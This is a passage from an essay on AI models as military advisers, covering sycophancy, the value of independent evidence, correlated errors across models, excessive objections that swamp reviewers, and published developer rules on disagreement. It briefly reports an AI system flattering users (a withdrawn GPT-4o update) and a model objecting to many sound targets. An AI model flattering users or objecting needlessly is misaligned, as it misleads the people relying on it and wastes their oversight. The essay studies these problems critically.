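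The bias was in the planner's evidence, so rewriting his question, which was already neutral, would have made no difference. The correcting adviser noticed the bias by asking what the crews would have reported if they had missed. The table shows why it asked for a photograph. The percentages are invented, and the last column assumes that the planner began with even odds and received only the evidence in that row.

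| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the raid hit the yard | Chance if it missed | Chance that the raid hit, given this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most crews report success | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A photograph shows fresh craters in the yard | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| No trains pass through for three days | 70% | 10% | 88% |

The adviser should then ask for the photographs that aircraft took as they dropped their bombs, and for any record of the bombers' tracks that did not come from their own navigators. It should also ask how the squadrons chose which aircraft carried cameras. Each answer would help explain why bombs missed, which a photograph of an undamaged yard would not.

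Lastly, the adviser should question the aim of the raid. A planner who only counts hits will not learn whether the enemy repaired the yard within days. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a scoring guide that gives credit for suggesting that users may be "asking the wrong question". This is the first step in double-loop learning, in which people question their goals as well as their methods.

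An adviser that tries to correct errors can also be useless if it gives a planner who must decide tonight only a list of unobtainable evidence. Cloud may hide the yard for weeks, as it hid Berlin in the winter of 1943. The adviser therefore gave a provisional answer first and named one piece of evidence before the others.

### An adviser without a career

Unlike Dickins, a language model has no career to protect, but it also lacks the standing that let Blackett threaten to resign. The people it annoys can change its instructions, retrain it or buy another model.

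The company behind a model has some standing to refuse a customer's terms. According to Savage Minds, Anthropic restricted the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk" and removing its products. That dispute was about permitted uses rather than candid advice, but it shows that a military customer can replace a supplier that refuses its terms. Users in experiments have also been less satisfied with candid models.

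An officer without any purchasing power can do something similar, because GenAI.mil offers several chatbots and he can try another if the first one objects. The candid adviser in the earlier example approved only 20% of flawed plans. If three such advisers judged independently, at least one would approve a flawed plan 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). An officer who reported only that approval would be misleading his superiors, even though each adviser had been candid. A shared log would let his superiors see any objections he left out.

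Comparing several models, even honestly, can miss errors that the models share. Srivatsan and PLA Daily both want to compare different models, but Srivatsan rightly warns that agreement between systems trained on the same assumptions is not independent confirmation. Copies of one model are the extreme case. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

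If n estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five models provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that figure above 1.7. A photograph of the railway yard would add more information than a fourth or fifth model.

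A model can also object far more often than any human. At 42 targets an hour, it would review about 1,000 a day. If 20 of them were mistakes, the candid adviser would object to 16 of those and to 98 sound targets, and reviewers would soon ignore it. A model could rank its objections by how much harm a mistake would do, and interrupt reviewers only when the potential harm is greatest.

Even an accurate system may not be believed. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but men in the control room reported it descending towards them. People may also be too afraid to give an AI adviser accurate information. The Runway, an Australian Air Force website, has published an argument that political pressure distorts the data Chinese military AI depends on. A model trained to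 be candid will still give slanted advice if all the reports it receives are slanted.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their models should disagree. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give honest opinions, point out when a course of action seems mistaken, and then respect the decision of the people in charge. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist by deceiving people or secretly doing poor work. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or change their position merely to agree. If a request seems to conflict with the user's own goals, the model should say so briefly and then let the user decide.

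Both sets of rules resemble the military custom of objecting until the commander decides. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Anthropic's document relying more on explaining values and OpenAI's more on specific rules and examples. Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, argued in War on the Rocks that Claude's constitution lacks the strict rules and division of authority found in the US Constitution. He suggested that the Pentagon either write clear operating instructions for its models or work with the companies on a framework for training military models.

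A model's objection normally goes only to the person who asked, whereas a Dissent Channel message goes to the Secretary of State. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude, at least for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. This is sensible while models make mistakes that they cannot recognise, but it also means a planner can delete a model's warning without anyone else knowing, unless his organisation keeps a log.

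Written rules show only how a company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI soon withdrew the update.

| Design choice | Organisational precedent | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn opinions into neutral questions | Written judgements before a meeting | Large fall in sycophancy in three models (Dubois and colleagues) | Leaves biased evidence untouched |
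| Ask for independent evidence | Butt's use of photographs | Strong in the bombing war, little tested with AI | The evidence may arrive too late |
| Train against agreement | Rewarding staff who bring bad news | Newer models resist "right?" but still follow stated preferences (Parikh) | The model may learn a phrase, or resist true corrections |
| Use a model as devil's advocate | Israel's review unit | Suggestive results in one group experiment | A compulsory objection carries no information by itself |
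| State confidence and score forecasts | Canadian intelligence forecasts | Good for human analysts | Each new model needs a new record |
| Log and replay advice | Officers' minutes on scientists' reports | By analogy only | Officers may avoid consulting the model |
| Train users | Patriot and AEGIS crews | Case studies | People forget under pressure |
| Compare several models | Rival intelligence agencies | Models often share errors | Officers can pick the answer they like |
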